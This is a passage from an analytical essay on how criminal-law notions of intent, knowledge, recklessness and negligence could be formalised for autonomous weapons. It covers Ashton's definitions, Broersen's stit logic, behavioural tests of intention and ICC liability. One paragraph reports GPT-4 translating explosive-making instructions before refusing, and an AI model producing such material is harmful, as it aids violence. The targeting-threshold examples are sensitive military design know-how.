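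### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) starts from criminal law, mainly English, and defines several kinds of intent. The law treats some side effects as intended, which the definitions above never do.

| Kind | The agent intends a result if | Side-effect version | Terror version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | it has a choice, can observe the result, foresees that its action can cause it, and aims at it | the death is not intended | the death is intended, as a means |
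| Oblique | it intends something else and is almost certain that the result will follow from the action, or from the action and its success | the death is intended if it is almost certain | the death is already directly intended |
| Ulterior | it is committed to acting in some foreseeable future situation and would directly or obliquely intend the result there | before launch, if the weapon's rules allow a strike that is almost certain to kill | before launch, if the rules call for such a killing |

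Means count as directly intended if the final result requires them. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he still intended to corrupt a public official.

The standard example of oblique intent is someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect insurance on it. He gains nothing from the passengers' deaths but knows that the explosion will almost certainly kill them. Ashton adds a case in which the bomb has only a 50% chance of exploding. The deaths are then not almost certain when he plants it, but he still obliquely intends them because they are almost certain if his plan succeeds. Likewise, in the side-effect version, the weapon obliquely intends the civilian's death if destroying the truck would almost certainly kill him, even if the munition is unreliable.

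English law recognises an exception for results that someone acts to avoid. A father may throw his child from a burning building, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury, because the fire would otherwise kill the child.

An attacker obliquely intends a death when they are certain their attack will cause it but do not aim to cause it. American law calls roughly this state of mind knowledge. Proportionality allows some of these deaths, so a rule barring an autonomous weapon from causing any of them would be stricter than international humanitarian law. Oblique intent also cannot establish a breach of the ban on violence whose primary purpose is to terrorize civilians, because expecting to cause terror is not enough to make it the purpose.

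Ashton's definition of direct intent has a flaw. It accepts either an explicit aim or an "implicit aim", which exists if the agent could have taken another action that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Courts do infer intention from choices in this way, for instance when someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires.

Read literally, though, this condition covers nearly every foreseen risk. Holding fire is less likely to kill the civilian than striking is, so the weapon would directly intend his death in the side-effect version too, even if the strike had only a 1% chance of killing him. Ashton does not apply the definition this way to the bomb on the aircraft, and counts those deaths as obliquely intended. To distinguish direct from oblique intent, a program should infer an aim only when no other aim explains the choice.

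Ulterior intent is useful because people can test for it before launch. If a weapon's policy is fixed, inspectors can simulate a truck with a civilian beside it and see what the weapon would do, even if that situation is unlikely to occur. Ashton notes that under the English law on attempts, a program that would intentionally commit a crime in some rare situation might count as already committing one when someone deploys it.

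### Planners that leave people out

A weapon could pass a test for intended harm because its software takes no account of people. Suppose the planner gets 10 points for destroying the truck, loses 1 for striking, and has no term for civilian deaths. If the civilian were certain to die whatever the weapon did, holding fire would still score 0 and striking would score 9, so by this test the weapon doesn't intend his death. Nor would it intend the deaths of fifty people in the street, even if those deaths were certain.

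Ward and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They draw the agent's model as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If deaths don't affect the planner's utility, no such path exists. A path isn't enough to show intent, since a planner penalized for deaths also has one and may not intend them.

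A planner can intend deaths even if its objective does not mention people. Suppose the objective is to get a convoy through a village quickly, and the software predicts that killing one civilian will make the rest flee and clear the road. A path now leads from the death through the empty road to the score, so the weapon intends the death. The test detects this plan even if no human had it in mind, which is probably the strongest argument for including such a test.

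Indifference requires other checks. The planner whose objective leaves people out fails Walzer's requirement to accept sacrifices to spare civilians. It also obliquely intends any death that its model predicts as almost certain. But if the model has no variable for people, it predicts no deaths, and the weapon has no oblique intent. Designers could therefore avoid every finding of intent by giving the weapon less information. To prevent this, a legal check would need to require a forecast of civilian harm before it examined intent.

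### Systems with nothing to inspect

Some learning systems choose actions without predicting outcomes. During training, they learn a value for each action in each situation, and afterwards they take the action with the highest value. Given an image of the truck and the civilian, such a weapon might store 7.2 for striking and 5.1 for waiting. No one can tell from these numbers whether training rewarded destroying trucks or frightening villages. There is also no plan from which to delete the civilian. Ashton describes such learners as planning only implicitly, through the rewards they come to expect.

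Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hold that nobody can verify whether a system complies with the doctrine of double effect if the system is a complete black box. In their example, two self-driving cars with the same utilities must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Inspectors therefore need access to at least the system's intentions and prohibitions. A system could report its own intentions, but inspectors would then have to trust those reports.

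Ward and colleagues propose getting round this by changing the environment and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They apply the method to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Researchers trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and kept going to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did collect it.

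They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised taking the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user said they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

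A weapon could fail the test for a similar reason. Suppose testers guarantee the civilian's death by placing a dummy on the ground beside the truck. The weapon classifies the dummy as a wounded person and holds fire. Its behaviour has changed, so the test implies that it had intended to kill the civilian, when it held fire because of a rule that protects the wounded.

The terror version is difficult for a different reason, because a weapon that sees only images may be unable to detect that a village is already frightened. The testers could retrain it in a simulation where the villagers never become frightened and see whether it still learns to strike. This would show what the training rewards, but it might show little about the weapon already in the field.

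### Whether machines have intentions

These tests can detect something that resembles an intention, but whether it is one is disputed. Ashton assumes that intention can exist outside the human mind and gives examples. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food and plan ahead to use a tool. Octopuses use tools, and a swarm of bees compares nest sites before choosing one. Criminal law also attributes intentions to companies, although Ashton accepts that companies consist of people who have intentions. The animal examples are better evidence that intention does not require a human brain than that a table of action values has intentions.

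On the opposing view, calling a machine's behaviour intentional is only a convenient way to predict it. Daniel Dennett named this approach the intentional stance. A chess player may find it useful to think that a program wants to protect its queen, without believing that it wants anything. The behavioural test seems open to this reading, because a thermostat passes it. If something else keeps the room warm, the heating stays off, so by that test the thermostat apparently intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, but consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

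A check that stops attacks does not need to settle this dispute. If the civilian's death is a step towards the weapon's goal, which is a fact about its software, that is a reason to block the strike on either view. Blame is different because it usually requires someone who could understand that the act was wrong, as the argument about right reasons suggests.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do. If liability required intention, people could escape it by using a program to do the harm. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold AI to objective standards, which do not depend on what happens inside the program. The law could presume that an agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose liability without fault.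 They stress that the people who design, deploy and use the programs are the responsible actors, not the programs.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to describe AI systems in terms of intention. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents kept pursuing goals and developed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person.

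Objective standards avoid the problem of the weapon's opacity because nobody has to find a plan inside it. They suit rules about care and foreseeable harm, but they fit the terror ban badly. The civilian's death and the village's fear are foreseeable in both versions of the truck case. If the law presumed that attackers intend whatever they can foresee, it would treat the two strikes alike. Either the terror ban would then cover many attacks that IHL allows, or courts would have to look for the purpose elsewhere.

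A court could look at the pattern of attacks, as the judges did in Galić, and at the orders behind them. A commander might choose a village and an hour so that everyone would be watching, then send a weapon programmed only to destroy trucks. The weapon's plan would be the same as if the commander had wanted only to destroy the trucks, so it would pass any test for intended harm.

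## Knowledge, recklessness and negligence as conditions in a program

A weapon may contain no evidence of a commander's purpose. But many crimes do not require proof of purpose. Courts can convict people based on what they knew or the risk they took, and a program's records may contain evidence of both.

### Levels of culpability

The American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. It defines four kinds of culpability. A prosecutor must prove the required kind for each material element of an offence, such as the death in a homicide. The Code largely confines strict liability, which requires no particular state of mind, to minor offences.

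| Level | State of mind | If the strike on the truck kills a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The death is the person's conscious object | He wants the civilian dead |
| Knowledge | He is practically certain that his act will cause the death | He knows the blast will kill the civilian |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He sees that a civilian may be in range and fires without good reason |
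| Negligence | He is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | He never checks who is there |
| Strict liability | Irrelevant | The death is enough |

For recklessness and negligence, the conduct must also fall grossly short of what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do.

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a campaigner who blows up a factory although she is practically certain that the night guard will die. Her state of mind is knowledge, which is roughly what the previous section called oblique intent.

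Other legal systems divide these states of mind differently. English law can treat the guard's death as intended. Under German law, someone who foresees a possible death and accepts it acts intentionally, whereas an American court would usually find recklessness. The Statute of the International Criminal Court has its own scheme. A program built on the American levels would misstate the law in many places.

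### Broersen's three operators

Broersen (2009) expressed most of these levels as formulas in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, published in the *Journal of Applied Logic* in 2011. The paper leaves out purpose because its logic cannot represent goals or intentions.

"Stit" stands for "seeing to it that". Let w be the weapon and s the statement "no protected person is killed". The formula [w]s, which Broersen writes [w xstit]s, means that the weapon's present choice guarantees s at the next moment, whatever anyone else does. With ¬ for "not", [w]¬s means that the choice guarantees that a protected person is killed, while ¬[w]s means only that it doesn't guarantee s.

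The knowledge operator, K, covers every situation that the weapon cannot rule out. A situation is a moment together with one complete course of events, so the weapon can be unsure about the effects of its own action as well as about its surroundings. K[w]s means that the weapon *knowingly* sees to it that s, because its choice guarantees s in all these situations. People do far more than they knowingly do, as in Broersen's example of someone who sends an email and also brings about many things they are unaware of.

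An agent in this logic cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment. If the person beside the truck can still save himself by diving behind a wall, the weapon cannot know that its strike will kill him.

Obligation needs two more symbols. V marks a violation, and □ means "on every course that events could take from this moment". Broersen then defines the simplest obligation:

O[w]s = □(¬[w]s → [w]V)

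In words, any choice that fails to guarantee s guarantees a violation.

### Five obligations

Changing the condition before the arrow gives other obligations.

| Obligation | Formula | The weapon commits a violation if it | Level in Broersen's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | □(¬[w]s → [w]V) | does not guarantee safety | strict liability and negligence |
| O′ | □([w]¬s → [w]V) | guarantees a death | strict liability and negligence |
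| OK | □(¬K[w]s → [w]V) | does not knowingly guarantee safety | recklessness |
| OK′ | □(K¬[w]s → [w]V) | knows that it is not guaranteeing safety | between recklessness and knowledge |
| OK″ | □(K[w]¬s → [w]V) | knowingly guarantees a death | knowledge |

Broersen found OK′ while writing the definitions and takes it as a sign that the legal categories could be finer.

The truck case shows how the five differ. Suppose the munition cannot miss, and ignore the truck's crew.

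| What the weapon can tell before it strikes | Obligations breached |
|---|---|
| A civilian is beside the truck and cannot escape | all five |
| A civilian is at the edge of the blast and may or may not reach cover | O, OK, OK′ |
| The person cannot escape and may be a civilian or a fighter; he is a civilian | O, O′, OK |
| The same, but he is a fighter | OK |
| Nobody protected is in range | none |

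In plain terms, the weapon would *know* that a strike will kill a protected person if this happens in every situation it cannot rule out. It would be *reckless* if this happens in some of those situations and it strikes without justification. It would be *negligent* if it failed to detect what a reasonable system would have detected.

The description of knowledge matches OK″, except that the plain operator also counts results nobody could prevent. If a shell from elsewhere is certain to kill the civilian, the weapon "sees to" his death even if it holds fire. Broersen has a stricter operator for deliberate action, which requires that the result was avoidable. It excludes, for example, the case of a man thrown from a building who kills the person he lands on. The five obligations omit this condition, though Broersen says one could add it.

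The description of recklessness differs from OK, which omits justification. OK also covers a weapon that strikes a fighter it could not identify, although no court would convict anyone of recklessly killing a civilian if the person killed was a lawful target.

This also contradicts the ranking in Broersen's introduction, which makes strict liability the most demanding level because no excuse about the agent's mind applies. In the formulas, OK is more demanding than O, because anything that breaches O also breaches OK, while a lucky strike breaches OK but not O.

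Negligence has no formula of its own. Broersen groups it with strict liability because what the agent actually knew is irrelevant to both, and leaves the question of what a reasonable person would have foreseen to a discussion outside the logic.

A further set of definitions replaces [w]V with K[w]V, so that the weapon knows it is committing a violation. These definitions describe an agent aware of its duty, but they would be a poor basis for a legal check. Under them, a program that nobody had told about cultural property would have no such duty towards a museum, yet ignorance of the law is normally no defence.

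Broersen also states that these obligations cannot conflict. This is true only if at least one option avoids a violation, which the definitions do not guarantee. If V follows whatever the weapon does, the weapon is obliged to ensure both s and ¬s.

### What all-or-nothing knowledge leaves out

The *Model Penal Code* requires practical certainty for knowledge of a result. Broersen's logic requires complete certainty, so a 99.9% chance of killing the civilian does not count as knowledge. A one-in-a-million chance of a death breaches OK, so OK forbids nearly every attack, as an absolute ban on risk would.

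The logic also cannot represent a confident mistake. Whatever an agent knows is true, and whenever it does not know something, it knows that it does not. A real classifier can classify a road as empty with complete confidence while a child is standing on it. Adding a protected person's death to the condition for recklessness would not solve this, because the weapon cannot have known that the strike was safe if such a person died, so every such death would count as reckless.

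*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds beliefs, which can be false. Its example comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient's chart suggests that his stomach is empty, but he ate a full meal an hour before admission. The anaesthetist gives him a drug that is deadly after a recent meal, and he dies. She caused his death but seems to have an excuse, because she relied on the chart.

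The model assigns a value to each outcome and a probability to each situation. Given her beliefs, the anaesthetist ought to choose the option with the highest expected value. A successful anaesthetic is worth 1, withholding it 0, and the patient's death −1. If she believes there is a 90% chance that the patient's stomach is empty, giving the drug has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she ought to give it.

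The excuse depends heavily on those values. Few people would accept a 10% risk of killing a patient who could wait while someone checked when he last ate. If his death were worth −20, giving the drug would score 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and she should withhold it. A weapon's designers could likewise excuse nearly any strike by giving deaths a low enough weight.

In the model, belief requires a probability of 1, so the anaesthetist doesn't strictly believe that the stomach is empty. Degrees of confidence affect only the expected values.

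False beliefs do make it possible to write a rule for negligence, although the paper does not include one. Let B mean "the weapon believes" and R "a reasonable system in the weapon's place would believe":

□((B[w]s ∧ ¬R[w]s) → [w]V)

The weapon commits a violation if it believes the strike is safe when a reasonable system, R, would not. This matches the plain-language description of negligence, but all the difficulty now lies in defining R.

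Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, combine belief with an operator for intention. They distinguish causing a result, causing it knowingly and causing it intentionally, and assign degrees of blame to the combinations. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, leaves belief for future work but adds a condition that the agent could knowingly have prevented the result, and also covers omissions. Suppose a civilian walks up to the truck while a munition is in flight. The weapon is responsible for the omission if it knows it is not preventing his death and could have diverted the munition knowing that this would save him. This fits the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

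The intention operator still doesn't capture purpose. Under its axioms, an agent that intends one thing also intends whatever it knows must accompany it. If the weapon intends to destroy the truck and knows that this cannot happen without killing the civilian, the axioms imply that it also intends to kill him. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that would count as knowledge. To separate a means from a side effect, a program would still need a test like those in the previous section.

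### From levels of blame to design rules

Definitions of culpability are not written as instructions. Robinson, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, criticises American codes for defining when someone deserves blame for taking a risk without defining which risks the law prohibits. A programmer needs the prohibition, and in war most of it has to come from IHL. The levels then suggest three rules:

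- **Refuse to act on known harm.** If the weapon knows that its target is a protected person, it holds fire. If it knows that the strike will kill a civilian incidentally, proportionality decides.
- **Refuse unjustified risk.** If some situations that the weapon cannot rule out include a protected person's death, it strikes only if the rules on doubt, precautions and proportionality allow it.
- **Look again before acting.** If another observation could change the decision and is feasible, the weapon makes it first.

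The rule about looking again affects whether a risk is justified. Suppose, with invented values, that destroying the truck is worth 10, a civilian death is worth −20, and there is a 30% chance that a civilian is in range. Striking now scores 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4. A second look takes twenty seconds and would show whether a civilian is in range, but there is a 10% chance that the truck leaves in the meantime. If the weapon looks again and strikes only when the area is clear, the score is 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. Striking at once is therefore an unjustified risk, even though its score is positive, because looking first scores higher.

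If the chance of losing the truck were 50%, looking would score only 3.5. Striking would then score higher, though the legal tests might still forbid it. The weapon can also use the calculation to decide when to stop looking, because an observation that cannot change the decision has no value.

Investigators would need to know what information the weapon had at each stage of a decision. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, distinguish three stages of an agent's knowledge, which are roughly what it knows before choosing (*ex ante*), once it has chosen (*ex interim*), and after everyone's choices are revealed (*ex post*). A weapon's log should record these stages separately, so that investigators don't treat video recorded after a strike as evidence of what information the weapon had before it.

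### Does the rule reward ignorance?

These logics start from the humane idea that ignorance can excuse a failure to act. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019), also by Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, gives the example of a doctor who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but should be excused because she does not know how. Applied to a weapon, this idea gives forces a reason to use poor sensors, as do the bans tied to a weapon's own evidence discussed earlier.

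Broersen's formulas show which rules have this defect. A weapon with worse sensors can rule out fewer situations, so K[w]¬s is true less often and the rule against known harm stops fewer strikes. But K[w]s is also true less often, so the weapon breaches OK more easily. A rule about risk is therefore stricter on a weapon that knows less, provided that the weapon represents its own uncertainty. The planner from the previous section has no variable for people, so it does not represent this uncertainty and passes both checks.

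The usual reply is to add a duty to investigate. Criminal law has a version of this in the doctrine of wilful blindness, which applies to someone who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure such failures in companies. Each available check gets a score:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + time taken ÷ reference time)

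A company has actual knowledge if it ran a check with a high enough score. It has constructive knowledge, meaning the law treats it as knowing, if such a check was available but the company did not run it. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding a check that was almost free and almost certain to be right. Recklessness includes relying on a check despite evidence that it is unreliable, such as using a self-driving car's vision system in snow after testing it only in sunshine and seeing it do badly in simulated winter conditions.

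Suppose a second look at the truck takes 20 seconds and is wrong 5% of the time. It scores 0.95 ÷ 1.33, or about 0.71, with a reference time of one minute, and about 0.92 with a reference time of ten minutes. If the threshold for constructive knowledge is 0.8, the choice of reference time determines whether the weapon is treated as if it should have known about the civilian.

The formula also gives an instant coin toss a score of 0.5, the same as a perfect check that takes exactly the reference time. For a weapon, it would be safer to set a minimum reliability first and consider speed afterwards. Perrier's simulation, which compares two invented firms on 62 synthetic documents, illustrates the method but doesn't test whether the scores match what courts would decide.

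A duty to run the available checks is not enough on its own, because a weapon built without a second camera does not breach that duty by failing to check a second view. Perrier deals with the corresponding problem in companies by treating a failure to build adequate systems as negligence. For weapons, the duty would likewise have to cover the people who choose the sensors, the training data and what the software can represent, because a weapon cannot check for a possibility it was not built to represent.

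### Who decides what is reasonable

The duty to investigate needs a standard, because every system could have looked longer or carried a better camera. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that AI developers should adopt the law's reasonable person standard. The reasonable person is more careful than the average person, who may sometimes text while driving. People cannot lower the standard by pointing to their own limitations. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man's haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbour's property after the neighbour had repeatedly warned him of the danger. The court rejected his defence that he was not intelligent enough to foresee the fire. Under this standard, a manufacturer could not excuse a weapon by saying that its recognition software was known to be erratic.

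Rane also discusses a 1949 case in which a young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline. A rat soaked in gasoline ran from the machine to a heater, caught fire and ran back, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but the company was liable because an explosion was foreseeable. Similarly, designers may not predict that a weapon will mistake a particular crutch for a rifle, but they can predict errors of that kind.

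One way to define a reasonable system is to compare it with others in use, but this would be too lenient if all of them were poor. An American court faced the same problem in 1932, when tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. It held the owner liable even though few tugs carried radios.

Comparing the weapon with a reasonable soldier avoids that problem but creates another, because soldiers and machines have different abilities. A soldier may recognise surrender far better than a machine, while a thermal camera can detect a person whom no soldier would see in the dark. The fairest standard for the person beside the truck is probably that of whichever performs each task better. Rane similarly argues that human standards should be only a lower bound for algorithms in policing.

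*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes judging the design of AI agents instead of their outputs, because most judges and juries lack the expertise to assess outputs. Its "Reasonable Agent Standard" requires a structure that keeps the agent and its user working towards a shared plan. An agent that acts over a long period would need confirmation steps and logs as well as permission at setup, and these features suit a weapon that searches for days. But the proposal concerns cooperation between a user and an agent, and a civilian near the target is not a user. It also lets a user's informed waiver weaken that user's claim, whereas the civilian has waived nothing.

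Whoever sets the standard for a weapon will also have to choose numbers, which courts have sometimes refused to do. In 1983 the Nevada Supreme Court reversed a conviction after the trial judge had told jurors that proof beyond reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The court held that the concept was inherently qualitative. A program needs a numerical threshold, so if states or courts do not supply one, the armed force that buys the weapon will probably set it in its test requirements, and so define reasonable care for its own attacks.

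Setting the standard well would require local knowledge as well as expertise in weapons. Rane describes AI systems that search drone footage of African national parks for poachers. Farmers along the park borders often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock, and a system built in an American laboratory is unlikely to distinguish the farmers from poachers. The farmers and their neighbours know what a man with a rifle is usually doing there, but they often have no say in how the software is built.

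## Whose state of mind the law judges

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, a criminal court looks for mens rea, the state of mind that makes an act a crime, in the people who built, launched or supervised the weapon. The court cannot try the targeting program, even if a logician has carefully defined recklessness for it.

A breach of IHL is not always a crime. If a force skips a feasible check and its weapon hits a family's car, the state has broken Article 57, but perhaps no one has committed a war crime, because war crimes also require a particular state of mind.

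### Intent, knowledge and "wilfully"

Under Article 30 of the 1998 Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person is guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different rule. He intends his conduct if he means to engage in it, and he intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way. The article therefore covers purpose and knowledge, the top two levels of the American scheme, and seems to leave out recklessness.

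Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" instead.

| Crime | Source | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians | ICC Statute, 8(2)(b)(i) | intends civilians to be the object of the attack |
| Launching an excessive attack | ICC Statute, 8(2)(b)(iv) | knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive |
| Attacking civilians | Protocol I, 85(3)(a) | acts wilfully |
| Launching an indiscriminate attack | Protocol I, 85(3)(b) | acts wilfully, knowing that the civilian harm will be excessive |
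| Attacking a person *hors de combat* | Protocol I, 85(3)(e) | acts wilfully, knowing that the person is *hors de combat* |

The crime in the last row requires actual knowledge, so it is narrower than the ban in Article 41. Someone who carelessly misses a surrender can violate Article 41 without committing this crime.

The crime of launching an excessive attack is harder to prove than a breach of the proportionality rule, because the harm must be "clearly" excessive. Under a footnote in the ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, the accused must have made this value judgement himself, and a court should evaluate it on the information he had. If a commander left software to compare the harm with the advantage and never did so himself, prosecutors would struggle to show that he knew the harm was excessive. The ICC Statute has no such crime for civil wars, although it makes attacking civilians a crime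 in both civil and international wars.

### Whether taking a risk is enough

Users of an autonomous weapon will seldom want civilians to die. They are more likely to launch it knowing that it makes mistakes, so their criminal liability depends largely on whether these crimes cover risk-taking. For this reason, Marta Bo's 2021 article on the responsibility gap, in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, concentrates on the mental element of attacking civilians.

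The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. It describes recklessness as the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges adopted this interpretation in 2003 and held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. They also said prosecutors must show that the accused was aware, or should have been aware, that the people he attacked were civilians. "Should have been aware" is the language of negligence, so the judgment is not entirely consistent in excluding it.

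The ICC's judges, by contrast, have moved away from recklessness. A pre-trial chamber accepted a form of it in the Lubanga case in 2007, but another chamber rejected it in the Bemba case in 2009. In 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga described the Article 30 standard for future events as virtual certainty. Some lawyers reply that "intentionally" in the crime of attacking civilians is a separate mental element, which the opening words of Article 30 allow. They argue that the ICC could read the word to include recklessness, as the Yugoslavia tribunal read "wilfully". Until the court settles the point, a launch that is a war crime under the tribunal's case law might not be one at the ICC.

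### A commander, an operator and a programmer

Suppose a commander reads test results showing that one in twenty of the vehicles the weapon attacks as armed trucks is a civilian vehicle. He then launches the weapon to make a single attack. A 5% chance is far from virtual certainty, so he does not meet the Article 30 standard. He might be reckless in the Galić sense, but "accepts the possibility" cannot be the whole test, because every commander accepts some possibility of error. A court would also have to ask whether he had a good reason to take this risk, and he might not have had one if a more reliable weapon was available.

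Suppose he orders 100 such attacks. The chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If a court treats the campaign as one decision, he was practically certain when he made it that civilians would be hit. Prosecutors must still show that he intended civilians to be the object of attack, and his lawyers would argue that he sent every weapon to find armed trucks. An artillery commander who fires thousands of shells also knows that some will land on homes, and courts do not usually treat that as attacking civilians.

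The comparison is imperfect because a stray shell misses its target, whereas this weapon hits what it selected. No international court seems to have decided such a case. The defence would fail anyway at some error rate, because the Galić judges accepted that indiscriminate attacks can amount to direct attacks on civilians. If half the vehicles the weapon struck were civilian and the commander kept launching it, judges could infer that he was content to attack whatever was on the road.

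**The operator.** Suppose the weapon classifies a vehicle as a farmer's truck and blocks an attack on it. An operator overrides the block, and the strike kills the farmer. If she believed the classification, she intended to attack a civilian, and both standards are met. She did not have that intent if she sincerely thought the software was wrong.

Her sincerity is hard to judge from one warning. Suppose the weapon had refused 40 attacks that week, and later checks showed that 38 of the refusals were mistaken because the vehicles were military. Ignoring the 41st warning would be understandable, though perhaps still careless. If 38 of the 40 refusals had been correct, ignoring the next one would look much worse. Investigators therefore need to know the history of the warnings and how much of it she had seen.

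Suppose a programmer lets the weapon attack at 90% certainty when 99% was achievable. He chose the figure years before the weapon was used, with no particular attack in mind. Prosecutors would have to link his choice to an armed conflict and show that he had the required intent. They could realistically do this only if he wanted the weapon to kill civilians or was practically certain that it would.

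Charging the programmer as an accomplice is also difficult. Article 25(3)(c) of the ICC Statute covers someone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a careless programmer has no such purpose. Accomplice liability also requires a crime, and there may not be one if the commander lacked the necessary intent.

Civil law offers victims little more. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. A company that built the weapon to meet the army's 90% requirement and reported the test results honestly would probably have this defence in an American court.

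### Command responsibility

Military commanders can also be guilty because of crimes their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the ICC Statute, a commander is responsible if:

1. forces under his effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
2. he knew, or "should have known" in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to; and
3. he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

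Line 2 is a lower standard than Article 30 because it covers a commander who should have known of the crimes but did not. For civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, Article 28 requires that they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. The Protocol's standard for superiors is between these two. It requires that they knew what was happening or had information that should have enabled them to conclude it.

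The lower standard helps less with autonomous weapons than it seems to. Line 1 requires a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one because it has no mens rea in law. The doctrine does not apply if the weapon is the only "subordinate" at fault, but it does if a human subordinate committed a crime with the weapon, for instance an operator who kept overriding correct refusals while the commander ignored the reports.

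Judging a commander on his own decision to launch a weapon, or to launch it again, would be more straightforward than treating the weapon as his subordinate by analogy, as some writers would. The analogy would mean convicting him of failing to supervise a machine, under a doctrine that relies on training, discipline and punishment, when he can ground the machine but not court-martial it. Once he has read that the weapon struck two buses in its first week, he knows more than he did at the first launch, and sending it out again unchanged becomes much harder to excuse.

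### The responsibility gap

Sparrow and another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, argued in the 2000s that autonomous machines can leave nobody to blame. Sparrow concluded that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical. The argument about weapons runs roughly as follows:

1. War can be just only if someone can fairly answer for each unlawful killing.
2. An autonomous weapon may carry out an unlawful killing that no human being intended or could have predicted.
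3. It is unfair to blame the programmers for this killing if they disclosed the weapon's limits.
4. It is unfair to blame the commander if he could not control or predict the weapon's choice of target.
5. The machine cannot answer for the killing, because nothing anyone does to it would be a punishment.
6. So nobody can fairly answer for the killing.
7. So using such weapons is wrong.

The most common reply rejects line 4. A driver who races past a school at 100 kilometres an hour cannot predict which child he will hit, or whether he will hit one, but we blame him for taking the risk. Likewise, a commander who uses a weapon knowing that it sometimes mistakes civilian trucks for military ones has chosen to expose people to that mistake. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) makes the milder point that a human still decided to use the weapon and may be easier to blame than a tool. It accepts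 that the gap argument is strongest where the weapon does something unpredictable and it seems unfair to hold the original decision-maker responsible.

The reply succeeds morally whenever the risk was unjustified, but the commander may still not be guilty of a war crime. If the ICC standard is virtual certainty, an unjustified 5% risk does not meet it. In that case the gap is in the law, and states could close it by making reckless attacks a crime.

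Drake, in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that lowering the mental threshold would not solve the problem. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, warns against stretching criminal law in ways that are unfair to the accused. He also describes a harder case, in which the technology becomes too fast for people to supervise effectively and a guilty mind may be impossible to prove. Even then, the law could still judge the earlier decision to launch a weapon that nobody could supervise.

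If the risk was small, justified and carefully checked, the commander is not at fault. Defenders of the argument would call this a gap as well. But a faulty artillery fuse can also kill a family when nobody is to blame, and few people conclude that using artillery is always wrong. Line 1 therefore looks too strong unless "unlawful" excludes unavoidable accidents.

The difficulty is more serious when several people each make a small mistake. Drake describes the American attack of October 2015 on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. An AC-130 gunship took off early without its list of protected buildings, and its video feed failed. The coordinates led to an empty field, so the crew searched for the target by eye and found a similar-looking building. Senior officers confirmed the new coordinates without checking their own list, and ground forces confirmed the target without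 seeing it. The strike lasted 29 minutes and continued after the air base learned that the building was a hospital. It killed 42 people and injured 37.

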